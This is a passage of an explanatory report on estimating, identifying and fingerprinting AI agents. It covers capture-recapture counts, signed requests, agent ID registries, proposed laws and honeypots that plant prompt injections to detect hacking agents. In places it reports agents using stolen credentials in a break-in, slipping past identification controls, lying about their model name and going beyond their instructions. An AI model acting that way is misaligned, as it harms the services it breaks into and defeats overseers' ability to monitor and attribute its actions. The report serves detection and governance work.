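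Security companies try to separate agents from other bots. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, HUMAN Security, saw traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grow by 7,851 per cent in a year, or about eightyfold. Crawlers collecting text to train models still made up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic, leaving less than a third for agents and other AI systems. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* points out that HUMAN Security sees only the traffic on its own platform, and that malicious visitors often disguise where they come from.

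Akamai, which also delivers and protects websites, found that agent traffic had fallen in nearly every industry since the sales week of late November 2025, even though total AI bot traffic had risen. The two companies have different customers and cover different periods, so both trends may be real, but neither reliably represents the whole web.

Web-traffic figures can be too high or too low, because they include many bots that aren't agents and miss agents whose traffic looks human. Six of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index identify themselves to websites much as the Chrome browser does, and use home or local internet addresses.

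| Source | What it counts | Population it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Tools and installations | Public MCP servers, with downloads for about a fifth of them | Private tools, tools on remote servers, actual use |
| Staufer and colleagues | Products | 30 prominent, general-purpose agents open to the public | Internal and specialised agents, the number of copies |
| Model and agent providers | Tokens, queries or conversations | One company's customers | Rivals' customers, models on private machines |
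| Web-traffic companies | Requests | Websites that use the company's services | Agents that work on private systems or pass as people |

### Estimating the agents on no list

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate a population they can't count in full. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more fish and count how many have marks. If a fifth of the new catch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

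The same reasoning works with two lists of agents. If the lists have n1 and n2 entries, and m agents appear on both, the estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m. Suppose a model provider lists 4,000 running instances, a booking website lists 1,500, and 300 appear on both. The estimate is 4,000 × 1,500 / 300, or 20,000. Together, the lists contain 5,200 different instances, so about 14,800 would be on neither.

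With these numbers, chance alone would usually shift the estimate by less than 2,000 in either direction. Matching errors can shift it much more. If the same instance has a different label on each list, it looks like two instances. If half of the 300 true matches are missed, m falls to 150 and the estimate doubles to 40,000.

The method also assumes that the population stays the same between the two counts, which is reasonable for fish over a few days but not for agents that may run for minutes. Suppose 20,000 instances are running at any time, and new ones replace half of them before the website makes its list. Only about 150 of the provider's instances will then appear on the website's list, and the estimate is again 40,000. But only 20,000 instances were running at each count, and 30,000 different instances across the two. Both lists would need to cover the same short period.

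A problem that is harder to fix arises when the same agents tend to appear on both lists. Suppose that 5,000 of the 20,000 instances are commercial agents that identify themselves, and the other 15,000 run on private machines and never appear on any list. The provider lists 4,000 of the commercial agents and the website lists 1,500 of them. If the lists are otherwise independent, about 1,200 agents will be on both, and the formula gives 5,000, which is the correct number of commercial agents but leaves out the private ones, three quarters of the total.

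If being on one list makes an agent k times as likely as the average agent to be on the other, the estimate equals the true number divided by k. A k of 2 would raise the overlap from 300 to 600 and halve the estimate to 10,000. If someone then missed half of those matches, the formula would return 20,000, which is correct only because the two errors cancel.

Stein's data includes a real example, although it involves tool servers rather than agents. The verified set included 841 servers from one well-known list of MCP servers and 781 from another. These came to 1,366 different servers, so 256 were on both lists. Capture-recapture would put the total at about 2,600, but Stein had verified 19,388. The estimate is too low, most likely because both lists favour prominent servers.

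Lists from rival model providers tend to cause the opposite error. In the example of the 41 agents, Provider A has 31 instances, Provider B has ten and none is on both lists, so the formula divides by zero. A list from a model provider and one from a website would work better, because an agent can easily appear on both. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. They still can't estimate how many agents have no chance of appearing on any list, such as those that run an open model on private hardware and use only private tools.

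## How can agents be made to identify themselves?

Two lists of agents are hard to compare when the same instance has a different label on each. If every provider recorded the same identifier for a given instance, most of the matching would be easy.

A good identifier would let the airline tell instance 17 from the travel agency's other 39 instances and find out that the agency is responsible for it. The identifier would stay the same when the instance moved to another cloud or switched to another company's model. The airline could check that the identifier was genuine, and the agency could cancel it if something went wrong.

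The labels in use today don't reliably identify individual agents. Chan and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that a user account separates one customer's activity from another's but doesn't distinguish between the agents that one customer runs. An access token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service in place of a password, usually identifies a user or a device, and only to that service. A program can also state its name in a line of text called the User-Agent header, but any other program can send the same line. According to the National Law Review, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over how Perplexity's agent had used this header to identify itself on Amazon's systems.

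### What the identifier contains

Chan and colleagues propose an ID that would combine the instance's label with attributes, meaning any information that could help others decide how to deal with the instance, such as its safety documentation. Different readers could see different attributes. An airline might learn only that the agency has passed a check, while a court could obtain a user's name.

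Before an airline relies on an agent's ID, it needs to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that the named issuer really issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. The encryption that protects ordinary websites prevents changes in transit, and a digital signature shows who issued the ID. Showing that the ID belongs to the instance is harder, because an attacker can copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each output.

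The airline also has to trust the issuer, a problem the paper leaves aside. Even an honest issuer can be wrong. The paper notes that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original safety documentation.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish an agent's label from the legal identity behind it. They use "identity binding" to mean confirming who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. This identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

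If the model company issues the identifier, it ends when the agency switches to a rival's model. An agency that issues its own identifier can keep it and update the attribute that names the model, but this identifier is weaker evidence because the agency is vouching for itself. As a compromise, the agency could issue the identifier, and each model company could add a signed statement that the instance had used its model between certain times.

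### One signed request, step by step

In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests. Web Bot Auth, a later set of IETF drafts, applies this standard to bots and agents. Suppose the travel agency uses Web Bot Auth when instance 17 searches for seats.

1. The agency creates a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical relationship. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on its own website. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one.
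2. The harness prepares the request and lists the parts that the signature will cover. These might be the airline's web address, the current time, an expiry time a few minutes later and a random number for use only once. The harness computes the signature from these parts and the private key. It adds the signature to the request, with a short code for the key and the address of the agency's website.
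3. The airline's server looks up the public key on the agency's website, or uses a copy that it saved earlier.
4. The server checks the signature. If anyone has changed the time or redirected the request to another site, the check fails. The server also rejects a request that has expired or that repeats a random number, which stops someone from recording a valid request and sending it again.
5. The server decides whether it accepts agents from this agency. It then writes a log entry with the time, the key's code, the request and the outcome.

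A valid signature proves that the sender could use a private key matching a public key on the agency's website, but not that the agency is honest, since a fraudster can also buy a domain name and sign requests. The signature protects only the parts of the request on the list. If the harness leaves the message body off the list, the signature is no evidence of which passenger or payment card the request contained.

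The main weakness of this method for combining records across providers is that the signing key normally belongs to the company operating the agents. If all forty instances sign with the agency's key, the airline's log shows one signer. The agency could give each instance its own key or add an instance number to the signed content. Adding a number is simpler, but the airline then has to trust the agency to number its instances honestly.

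If the harness signs an agent's requests, the agent can avoid signing by writing its own program to send them. A company could instead add signatures at the gateway through which its traffic leaves. Gateway signatures might have helped the moderators of DSEwiki, who had only the agents' own claims that they came from OpenAI. They would not have covered agents acting from accounts at other companies, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face break-in.

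By late 2025, OpenAI was signing requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Cloudflare was checking signatures for websites on its network. Other companies have begun to sell similar checks. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Fastly & Skyfire link AI agents to verified payments* that Fastly, which delivers and protects websites, has added credentials from the payments company Skyfire to its platform. Websites can use the credentials to identify agents, charge them and decide which to block. The partnership shows that companies expect demand for such checks, but it doesn't show how many agents carry the credentials.

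### Credentials that name the user and the agent

A signed request shows who sent it but not who gave permission for it. Websites commonly handle permission with OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise a program without sharing their password with it. Suppose a passenger, Ana, wants the agency's agent to change her booking. She logs in at the airline and approves the request. The airline's login service then gives the agent a token that works for an hour and only for that booking.

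If the token names only Ana, the airline's log will show that Ana changed her own booking. Token Exchange, an extension to OAuth published in 2020, lets a token name Ana as the subject and the agent as the "actor". The log can then show that instance 17 made the change for Ana. If she disputes the change, the airline knows which agent to ask about, and it can cancel that agent's access without locking her out.

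The same extension can record sub-agents. If instance 17 starts a sub-agent to choose a seat, it can exchange its token for one that allows only seat selection. The new token names the sub-agent as the current actor and instance 17 as an earlier one, so the airline receives part of the sub-agent's lineage with the request. Under the standard, the airline should decide whether to allow the action based only on the user and the current actor, and treat the earlier names as information.

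In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues object that an OAuth token works for a single service, so it can't link an agent's activity at one company to its activity at another, and that it can't link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Token Exchange only partly answers the second objection, because the login service has to support it and the parent agent has to request a new token. If instance 17 hands over its own token instead, the airline sees one agent doing everything.

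The first objection is more serious for combining the companies' logs. The hotel's login service issues its own token, and the hotel's log will match the airline's only if both tokens use the same name for instance 17. The agency could supply that name, but the two companies would need an agreed way to look it up.

Cancelling a credential across several companies also involves a trade-off between speed and privacy. If a thief copies a one-hour token ten minutes after it was issued, the token works for another fifty minutes unless services check it with the issuer at every request. Checking every time makes cancellation almost immediate, but it also shows the issuer when and where the agent uses the credential.

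### Registries built on domain names

Several proposals would use the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. In May 2026, the network security company Infoblox and the domain name seller GoDaddy (2026) announced support for two draft standards. DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID) would let a company publish details of its agents in its DNS records, so that other programs can find the agents and learn how to connect to them. The Agent Name Service (ANS) would give each agent a name under a domain that its operator already owns, along with a certificate to prove that the name is genuine.

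GoDaddy has built a proof of concept that links a customer to the customer's agent through a chain of evidence. It uses DNS records, certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for keys) and transparency logs (public records that make later changes easy to detect). In the travel example, the airline could follow the chain from an agent's certificate to the agency's domain.

This arrangement suits an agent that offers a service at a fixed address for months. It works less well for an instance that runs for two minutes, because computers across the internet keep copies of DNS records for minutes or hours. The agency could register one name for its rebooking agent and number the forty instances itself, but the public registry would list the product and its deployer, and only the agency would know how many instances were running.

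Many designs are also competing. An overview from a June 2026 workshop by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), lists about ten at the IETF that use DNS in some way, and others based on OAuth tokens. Most of the ITU's own drafts use other technologies, such as shared ledgers and digital certificates. Records that identify agents in different formats could still be combined, but somebody would have to establish which names belonged to the same agent.

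Singapore is the clearest example of a government testing the DNS approach. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that Cloudflare, Google, GoDaddy and Infoblox demonstrated a design called "Chain of Trust" in October 2026 with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the country's technology regulator. The design checks agents' identities during transactions between independent platforms. A demonstration can show that the parts work together, but not that thousands of companies would keep accurate records.

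On 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, a Singaporean member of parliament, proposed a national registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it had permission to do. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*, the minister Jasmin Lau replied that the work with industry would inform the government's assessment of whether it needs one. Singapore's Government Technology Agency is developing an internal registry of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them. That is a much easier task, because the government can require its own agencies to enrol.

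### American standards and the Stop Rogue AI Act

NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. It began its work on identity with a concept paper and asked for comments on how existing standards for logging in and granting permission could apply to agents. A concept paper comes well before a finished standard, and this one doesn't create a registry or require anyone to enrol.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards by a deadline for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). An organisation following the standards would keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems, use evidence beyond the vendor's word to verify who built and operates each one, and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

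NIST would have a year after the bill became law, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer's office said the bill was introduced on 9 September 2026, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced.

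The bill's summary describes inventories that organisations keep of agents on their own networks, with no central list. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes Gottheimer as saying that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". That overstates what it would do, because a public authority issues driver's licences and police anywhere can check them. The travel agency would know about its forty instances, but the hotel owner would be no better off. The inventories would still be useful for building a shared picture if NIST chose a common format and the organisations agreed to share them.

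| Scheme | What it would list | Who could consult it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID and ANS | Agents that companies publish under their own domain names | Anyone | IETF drafts in May 2026 |
| Singapore's proposed national registry | Agents and what they have permission to do | Anyone, under Tin's proposal | Government assessing the need, 4 November 2026 |
| Singapore's internal government registry | Public agencies' agents and the officers responsible | Public agencies | In development, November 2026 |
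| NIST's identity work | No list; guidance on identity and permission | – | Concept paper in early 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on each organisation's own systems | That organisation | Announced 9 September 2026, not law |

The backers of these schemes report partners, drafts and demonstrations but not how many agents have enrolled, so their reports don't show what share of agents already have an identifier. Some backers also have a commercial interest. GoDaddy helped to write the ANS draft, works with Singapore's regulator and supports the American bill. Its chief strategy and legal officer presents the internet's existing infrastructure as the blueprint in a Fortune article, *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026). Using that infrastructure may well be sensible, but GoDaddy would benefit if every agent needed a domain name.

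A registry also needs someone to check its members' claims. Axios reports that Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Such vetting can fail badly. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper describes how TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a badge.

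### Copied and stolen keys

All of these schemes depend on private keys, and software can copy a key as easily as any other file. Suppose each of the agency's forty instances has its own key, and someone copies instance 17's key to another machine and runs an agent with it there. There are now forty-one agents, but the airline still sees forty identifiers. If the new agent misbehaves, the airline's log points to instance 17.

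Shared records could help expose the copy. Suppose every request includes a running number that the signature covers. The real instance 17 sends request 101 to the airline and request 102 to the hotel, while the copy sends its own request 101 to a bank. No company sees anything strange in its own log, but anyone comparing the three logs would find two different requests numbered 101. They could then tell that two programs are using the key, but not which one is the original.

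The agency could prevent the key from being copied by storing it in a chip that makes signatures but never releases the key. An intruder who controlled the machine could still use the chip to sign with it. The chip would also complicate handovers, because the key couldn't move with instance 17 to another cloud. The agency would have to create a new key there and publish a signed statement that the new key replaced the old one. If that statement went missing, instance 17 would appear to be two different agents.

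An operator who can create identifiers freely can make one agent look like many without stealing a key, for example by giving a single instance a hundred identifiers. Chan and colleagues describe how such false identities can undermine an online vote. Tying each identifier to a verified person or company would limit the problem but would also require collecting more personal information.

False blame is the more serious danger for individuals. Chan and colleagues warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that heavy reliance on IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to show that the system failed. They say IDs probably shouldn't be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and an investigator who trusted the login names would have blamed the wrong people.

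A genuine key can also mislead investigators when its rightful holder uses it. If text on a web page tricks instance 17 into sending scam emails, the signatures will be valid and the agency's name correct, although the instructions came from an attacker. Users can also lend their identifiers, or use an identified agent to buy something for someone else, as adults can buy alcohol for teenagers. Each entry in a shared picture should therefore record which credential was used, and list the agent's identity as an inference that could be wrong.

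### Agents that never enrol

Many people who run open models on their own hardware have no reason to hide, and Chan and colleagues want enrolment to be easy for them. Their example is Let's Encrypt, which automated getting a security certificate for a website. A similar service could give people who run their own agents an identifier to attach to every request their agents make. Attackers wouldn't use it, or would use it under a false name.

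Services can put pressure on those who don't enrol by refusing agents without identifiers, as banks might, or by limiting how many requests such agents can make per minute. Enough pressure might make identifiers normal. Chan and colleagues note that secure web connections spread without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them.

The comparison with website certificates is only partly encouraging, because a website can't always tell whether a visitor without an identifier is an agent, an ordinary program or a person, whereas a browser can always tell whether a website has a valid certificate. Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional software has no agent ID either, so a service that demanded one from every program would lock out much harmless software. The service could create a separate entrance for agents, with faster access for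 those that identify themselves. To keep agents out of the human entrance, it would have to recognise them without their cooperation or ask human visitors to prove that they are people.

The second option would affect people who have never used an agent. Someone looking for a domestic violence shelter, or an employee contacting a journalist, may have good reasons not to prove who they are, whether or not they use an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could threaten personal safety, discourage whistleblowing and make people less willing to express new ideas. Even an identifier without a name can reveal a lot if many websites record it, much as cookies let advertisers track a browser across sites.

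Better design can reduce these drawbacks. An agent could carry a credential showing that a real person is answerable for it without revealing who that person is. CNA's *2 tech firms team up to build network* (2026) describes a network on which agents could make overseas transfers without exposing the customer's account details. But an organisation usually has to keep a record linking the credential to the person, so users would rely on that organisation's security and its willingness to resist improper demands for names.

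Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would ask for IDs mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, for example by moving large sums or contacting people. Agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with tighter limits. This seems a reasonable compromise between safety and anonymity, but it would leave large gaps in data on agents combined across providers. An agent could read web pages anonymously until it tried to make a payment, and its earlier activity would then be hard to link to the ID it presented.

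## How can an agent that does not identify itself be recognised?

An agent without an identifier still leaves traces, such as the rhythm of its clicks, the wording of its messages and the account used to pay for its server. A fingerprint is a pattern in an agent's outputs, traffic or behaviour that lets someone infer the model or agent without its cooperation. If an unidentified visitor fills in forms on an airline's website, the airline may want to know whether the visitor is an AI agent, which model it runs on and which instance it is, and each question needs different evidence. In tests, researchers can often tell agents from people and name the model, but they can't use the same fingerprints to tell an instance from its copies.

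### The first decoys for hacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer whose owner monitors the attackers it attracts. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) used one in late 2024 to find out whether AI agents were already attacking real machines. For about three months, they ran a vulnerable remote-login service at ten internet addresses in various countries, with domain names that suggested sensitive government systems.

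The researchers planted prompt injections, which are instructions meant for a language model, in the login message, in some files and in the output of common commands. One was an instruction to run a meaningless command before continuing. An ordinary attack program doesn't act on such text, so a visitor that complied was probably an AI agent or a curious person. The researchers then used response time to tell the two apart. In the laboratory, their agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Response time alone would not have identified agents, because most ordinary bots also replied within 1.7 seconds.

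The decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents, meaning visitors that had followed a planted instruction. A confirmed agent also had to reply quickly. One visitor followed the instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected that it was a person. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the think tank IAPS, reports that by early 2026 the same project had recorded over 21 million attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or about one confirmed agent per 7 million attempts.

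These numbers are a poor guide to how many agents were attacking computers. The decoy attracted mostly opportunistic attacks on low-value targets, and an agent that ignored the planted instructions looked like any other program. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. The count could therefore fall while the number of hacking agents rises.

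### Telling agents from people

Later studies looked at how agents use websites. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where visitors could book flights, shop and post on a forum. They ran seven browsing agents 1,000 times each and collected 546 sessions from 56 students. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on 80 per cent of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

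Classifying agents by browser details, such as fonts and screen size, gave an F1 score of 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or puts them in the wrong category. Three agents had identical browser details when run on the same Mac, so the classifier confused them. Classifying by typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave a score above 0.999. For example, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, while Manus pressed keys about 1.4 milliseconds apart. People typed much more slowly and less regularly.

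In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of evidence. They ran six agents 30 times each, recruited 30 people, and added 90 sessions from traditional web crawlers. The table shows the classifier's overall accuracy and its F1 scores for people and for Google's Gemini agent.

| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1 for people | F1 for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
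| Encryption settings when connecting | 77% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Header lines sent with each request | 82% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Mouse, keyboard and page activity (crawlers excluded) | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Headers and encryption settings were good at separating people from agents but useless for recognising Gemini, whose connections looked almost the same as those of Claude and ChatGPT. Timing was good for recognising Gemini but poor at separating people from agents. A website can therefore have strong evidence that a visitor is an agent but almost none about which agent it is. The website also needs time to collect evidence, since the combined classifier's F1 score was only a little above 0.6 after three requests.

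The near-perfect scores come from controlled sites, where the classifiers had already seen the same agents doing the same tasks. Kang and colleagues did not test new versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to decline as agents change. Wang and colleagues report that Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents they tested, while their own classifier recognised all of them. That shows a weakness in a deployed product, but the comparison favours the classifier because it had trained on those seven agents on that site.

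The samples of people were also small. If Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of the human sessions for testing, they tested about 109, and the classifier made no errors on them when it combined browser and behavioural evidence. By a rule of thumb, the true error rate after n trials without an error could plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is nearly 3 per cent. For the 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues, the same rule gives 10 per cent.

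### Why most alarms can be false

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can make a detector almost useless when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one session in 1,000 on the airline's website is run by a harmful agent. A detector catches 95 per cent of harmful agents (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of other sessions.

Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are harmful agents and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900 sessions. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are harmful, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then:

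share of alarms that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,050 for half of the alarms to be right. To be reasonably sure a detector met that rate, its makers would need to test it on more than 3,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. The human samples in the browsing studies are far too small for that.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If the airline applied another detector with the same accuracy to the 1,094 flagged sessions, it would keep about 90 of the 95 harmful agents and only ten of the 999 false alarms. About 90 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the two detectors' errors are independent. Both might wrongly flag, for example, a customer whose password manager fills in forms instantly.

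The airline would also need evidence of harm, because most of the agents it detects may be doing legitimate work. The travel agency's forty instances would look as automated as a thief's. Trying a list of stolen passwords is better evidence of bad intent than fast typing.

False alarms take time from the people who check them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 per cent unreviewed. In some workplaces, up to 99 per cent of alerts are false. A new detector that adds a thousand alarms to such a queue could make real attacks harder to find.

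### Naming the model and the harness

Models differ in the words they choose and the actions they take, and these differences can reveal which model an agent is using. Identification is easiest when the investigator can ask questions. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, LLMmap, which sends chosen questions to an application and identifies the model behind it from the answers, with over 95 per cent accuracy across 42 model versions. A website usually can't question a visiting agent this way, so it has to rely on the agent's actions.

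Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether an agent's actions are enough to identify its model. They gave 14 models the same harness and 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded every click, scroll and key press with its timing. They assumed that every visitor was an agent and used a classifier only to identify the model. The F1 score was 0.96 for the most easily identified model on its best set of tasks, and the lowest score for any model was 0.45. Guessing would score about 0.07. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.75 for complete sessions.

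The harness mattered as much as the model. When the researchers trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its results fell almost to chance. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The experiment by Kang and colleagues also suggests that the harness matters, because three of their six agents ran on the same model and the classifier could still tell them apart. A website usually recognises a combination of model and harness, so a new harness can make a familiar model unrecognisable.

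Pasquini and colleagues studied agents that attack computers. They built decoy services that make a visitor reveal information about itself before it gets what it wants. For example, a decoy might hold passwords and release them only after the visitor has named its model and written a short record of the change it wants to make. If the model name is plausible, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system compares the writing with samples from known models.

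To decide what to ask for, the researchers define the discriminative power of each step:

δ(g) = average over pairs of different configurations of TV(g(A), g(B))

Here g is a step, such as writing the change record, and A and B are two combinations of model and harness. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much A and B differ in how often they give each answer. It is 0 if those frequencies are identical and 1 if A and B have no answers in common. It would be 0 for a box that accepts only "yes" and could be much higher for a free-text description.

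On two decoys, the system identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of cases. In a separate test with four harnesses, it identified the right one in 92 per cent of runs by using side effects, such as how long the harness waits for a command before timing out. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the declared names no longer helped to identify the model, but the agents' writing still did.

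Pasquini and colleagues also describe two earlier results based on narrower evidence. One group told the models of five companies apart with 97 per cent accuracy from the text of their replies. Another identified the right model family in 98 per cent of sessions from the sequence of commands that an agent ran on a decoy. That test covered seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario, so it doesn't show whether commands could distinguish two versions of the same model.

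Models outside the known set are a problem for all of these methods. Pasquini and colleagues' writing comparison picks the closest match among fifteen known models, so it could give a sixteenth model the name of one of those fifteen. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this problem by removing each model from the training data and checking whether the classifier ranked its sessions as less familiar than the rest. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to name when it was in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. A library of fingerprints would need updating for every important new model or harness, and its answers should include "unknown".

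### Why a fingerprint identifies a family

Browsing habits can identify individual people. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of over 150,000 people, which found that these habits were highly distinctive and changed only slowly. Each person has learned to use a computer in a slightly different way, but copies of an agent share the same model and harness, so they have the same habits.

Suppose the airline correctly recognises the travel agency's combination of model and harness. All forty instances produce the same kinds of pauses, clicks and sentences, so the chance that the visitor is instance 17 is one in forty, and a more accurate model classifier wouldn't improve it. If thousands of other companies use the same product, the fingerprint doesn't identify the agency either. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents with identical software and decision-making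 as the same system.

One instance can also have several fingerprints. If the agency switches instance 17 to a rival's model at midday, its behaviour before and after the switch may differ more than the behaviour of two separate copies. Behaviour also varies from run to run without a switch. In the study by Kang and colleagues, seven of the 30 ChatGPT runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the others. Neither similarity nor difference between two sessions therefore proves whether they came from the same instance. A match is weaker evidence when the fingerprint is common.

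To single out an instance, an investigator needs something its copies don't have, such as a login session, a file it stored or a detail that appeared only in its context. The clues that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in were of this kind, and would have worked whatever model the agents had used.

Collecting behavioural fingerprints also puts people's privacy at risk. To spot agents, a website has to record how all its visitors type and move the mouse, and those records could identify individual customers, though they can't identify an individual agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues mainly worry about harm to the agents' users, because a hostile website that recognises a model could choose an attack known to work on it.

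### What providers' records add

A model company knows which of its models a customer is using. The harness usually sends the text so far with each request, so the company could also tell instances apart by grouping requests that continue the same history, if it keeps the text and its contracts allow the analysis. A cloud company has less information, mainly which account a machine belongs to and when the machine runs.

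These records could help narrow a fingerprint match from a company's model to a particular customer. Suppose the airline concludes that a suspicious visitor between 14:02 and 14:09 was probably using a certain company's model. The company could search for accounts whose agents were working on the airline's site during those seven minutes. If it found one, the airline would have a customer to ask about, which mouse data could not provide. But searching millions of harmless sessions would face the same problem of false alarms, and would involve reading customers' private text.

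Anthropic could detect the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because the attackers relied on its coding agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as attackers spread their work over several companies, and they cite an attack on the Mexican government that used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each company could still have found misuse on its own service, but it might not have recognised that misuse as part of a larger operation.

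### The detection gap and the case for more decoys

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think there is probably a "significant detection gap" between conventional attacks and attacks by agents. Security software commonly looks for known malicious code or unusual network activity. An agent can write new code for each target and vary its approach, so defenders have fewer repeated patterns to learn. It may also look like the agents an organisation has authorised to manage its computers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents' fingerprints to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks, and to go out of date sooner.

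This is a forecast, and nobody has measured the size of the gap. The fingerprinting experiments give some reason to doubt that agents are too variable to recognise, since the agents left consistent patterns across hundreds of runs. But the researchers knew which agents they were looking for, which a defender usually doesn't. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions a defender needs to answer, and behavioural fingerprints mainly help with two of them, whether the activity comes from an agent and what software is behind it. The experiments leave the others open, including whether an agent is staying within its permissions, whether an incident belongs to a wider campaign and who is responsible.

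Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want more honeypots designed for agents. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so they expect almost no false alarms. In the earlier calculation, a honeypot raises p, the share of visitors that are harmful. If one visitor in 20 were a harmful agent instead of one in 1,000, about 83 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The argument is strongest for decoys inside a private network. A decoy on the open internet attracts many ordinary bots, and the early honeypot received 21 million attempts. The owner can be fairly sure that these visitors are malicious, but still has to work out which are AI agents.

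Decoys could also catch an organisation's own agents going beyond their instructions. A company might place a fake password file where none of its agents has reason to look, and investigate whenever one opens it. In the Hugging Face break-in, a few fake credentials among the exposed ones might have raised an alarm if OpenAI's agents had tried them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest putting decoys near computing clusters and cloud credentials, because an agent operating outside anyone's control would need such resources.

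They want governments and philanthropists to fund research on agent honeypots, and existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents. Amazon already runs tens of thousands of decoy sensors, so some of the equipment is in place. Better decoys may also yield more evidence from each visit. In the *Honeyval* (2026) tests, decoys that used a language model to write replies kept most hacking agents engaged for significantly longer than a decoy with fixed rules did.

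Even a large network of decoys would miss any attack that never touched one, and some attackers recognise decoys and leave. A rise in detections could mean more agents, or only that the decoys have become more convincing. Operators could distinguish these explanations more easily if they kept some decoys unchanged from year to year and recorded sightings in a common alert format like the one Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose.

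## What must be reported about agent incidents, and to whom?

When a decoy or bot detector picks up a suspicious agent, other organisations benefit only if someone reports it. Laws in the EU, California and New York require AI developers to report the most serious incidents to a government office. Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably have fallen below the thresholds in those laws, and the schemes that cover smaller events are voluntary or still in draft. Few of these laws and schemes require reports to include the details another organisation needs to find the same agent in its own records, such as the account the agent used.

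### Laws, guidance and drafts compared

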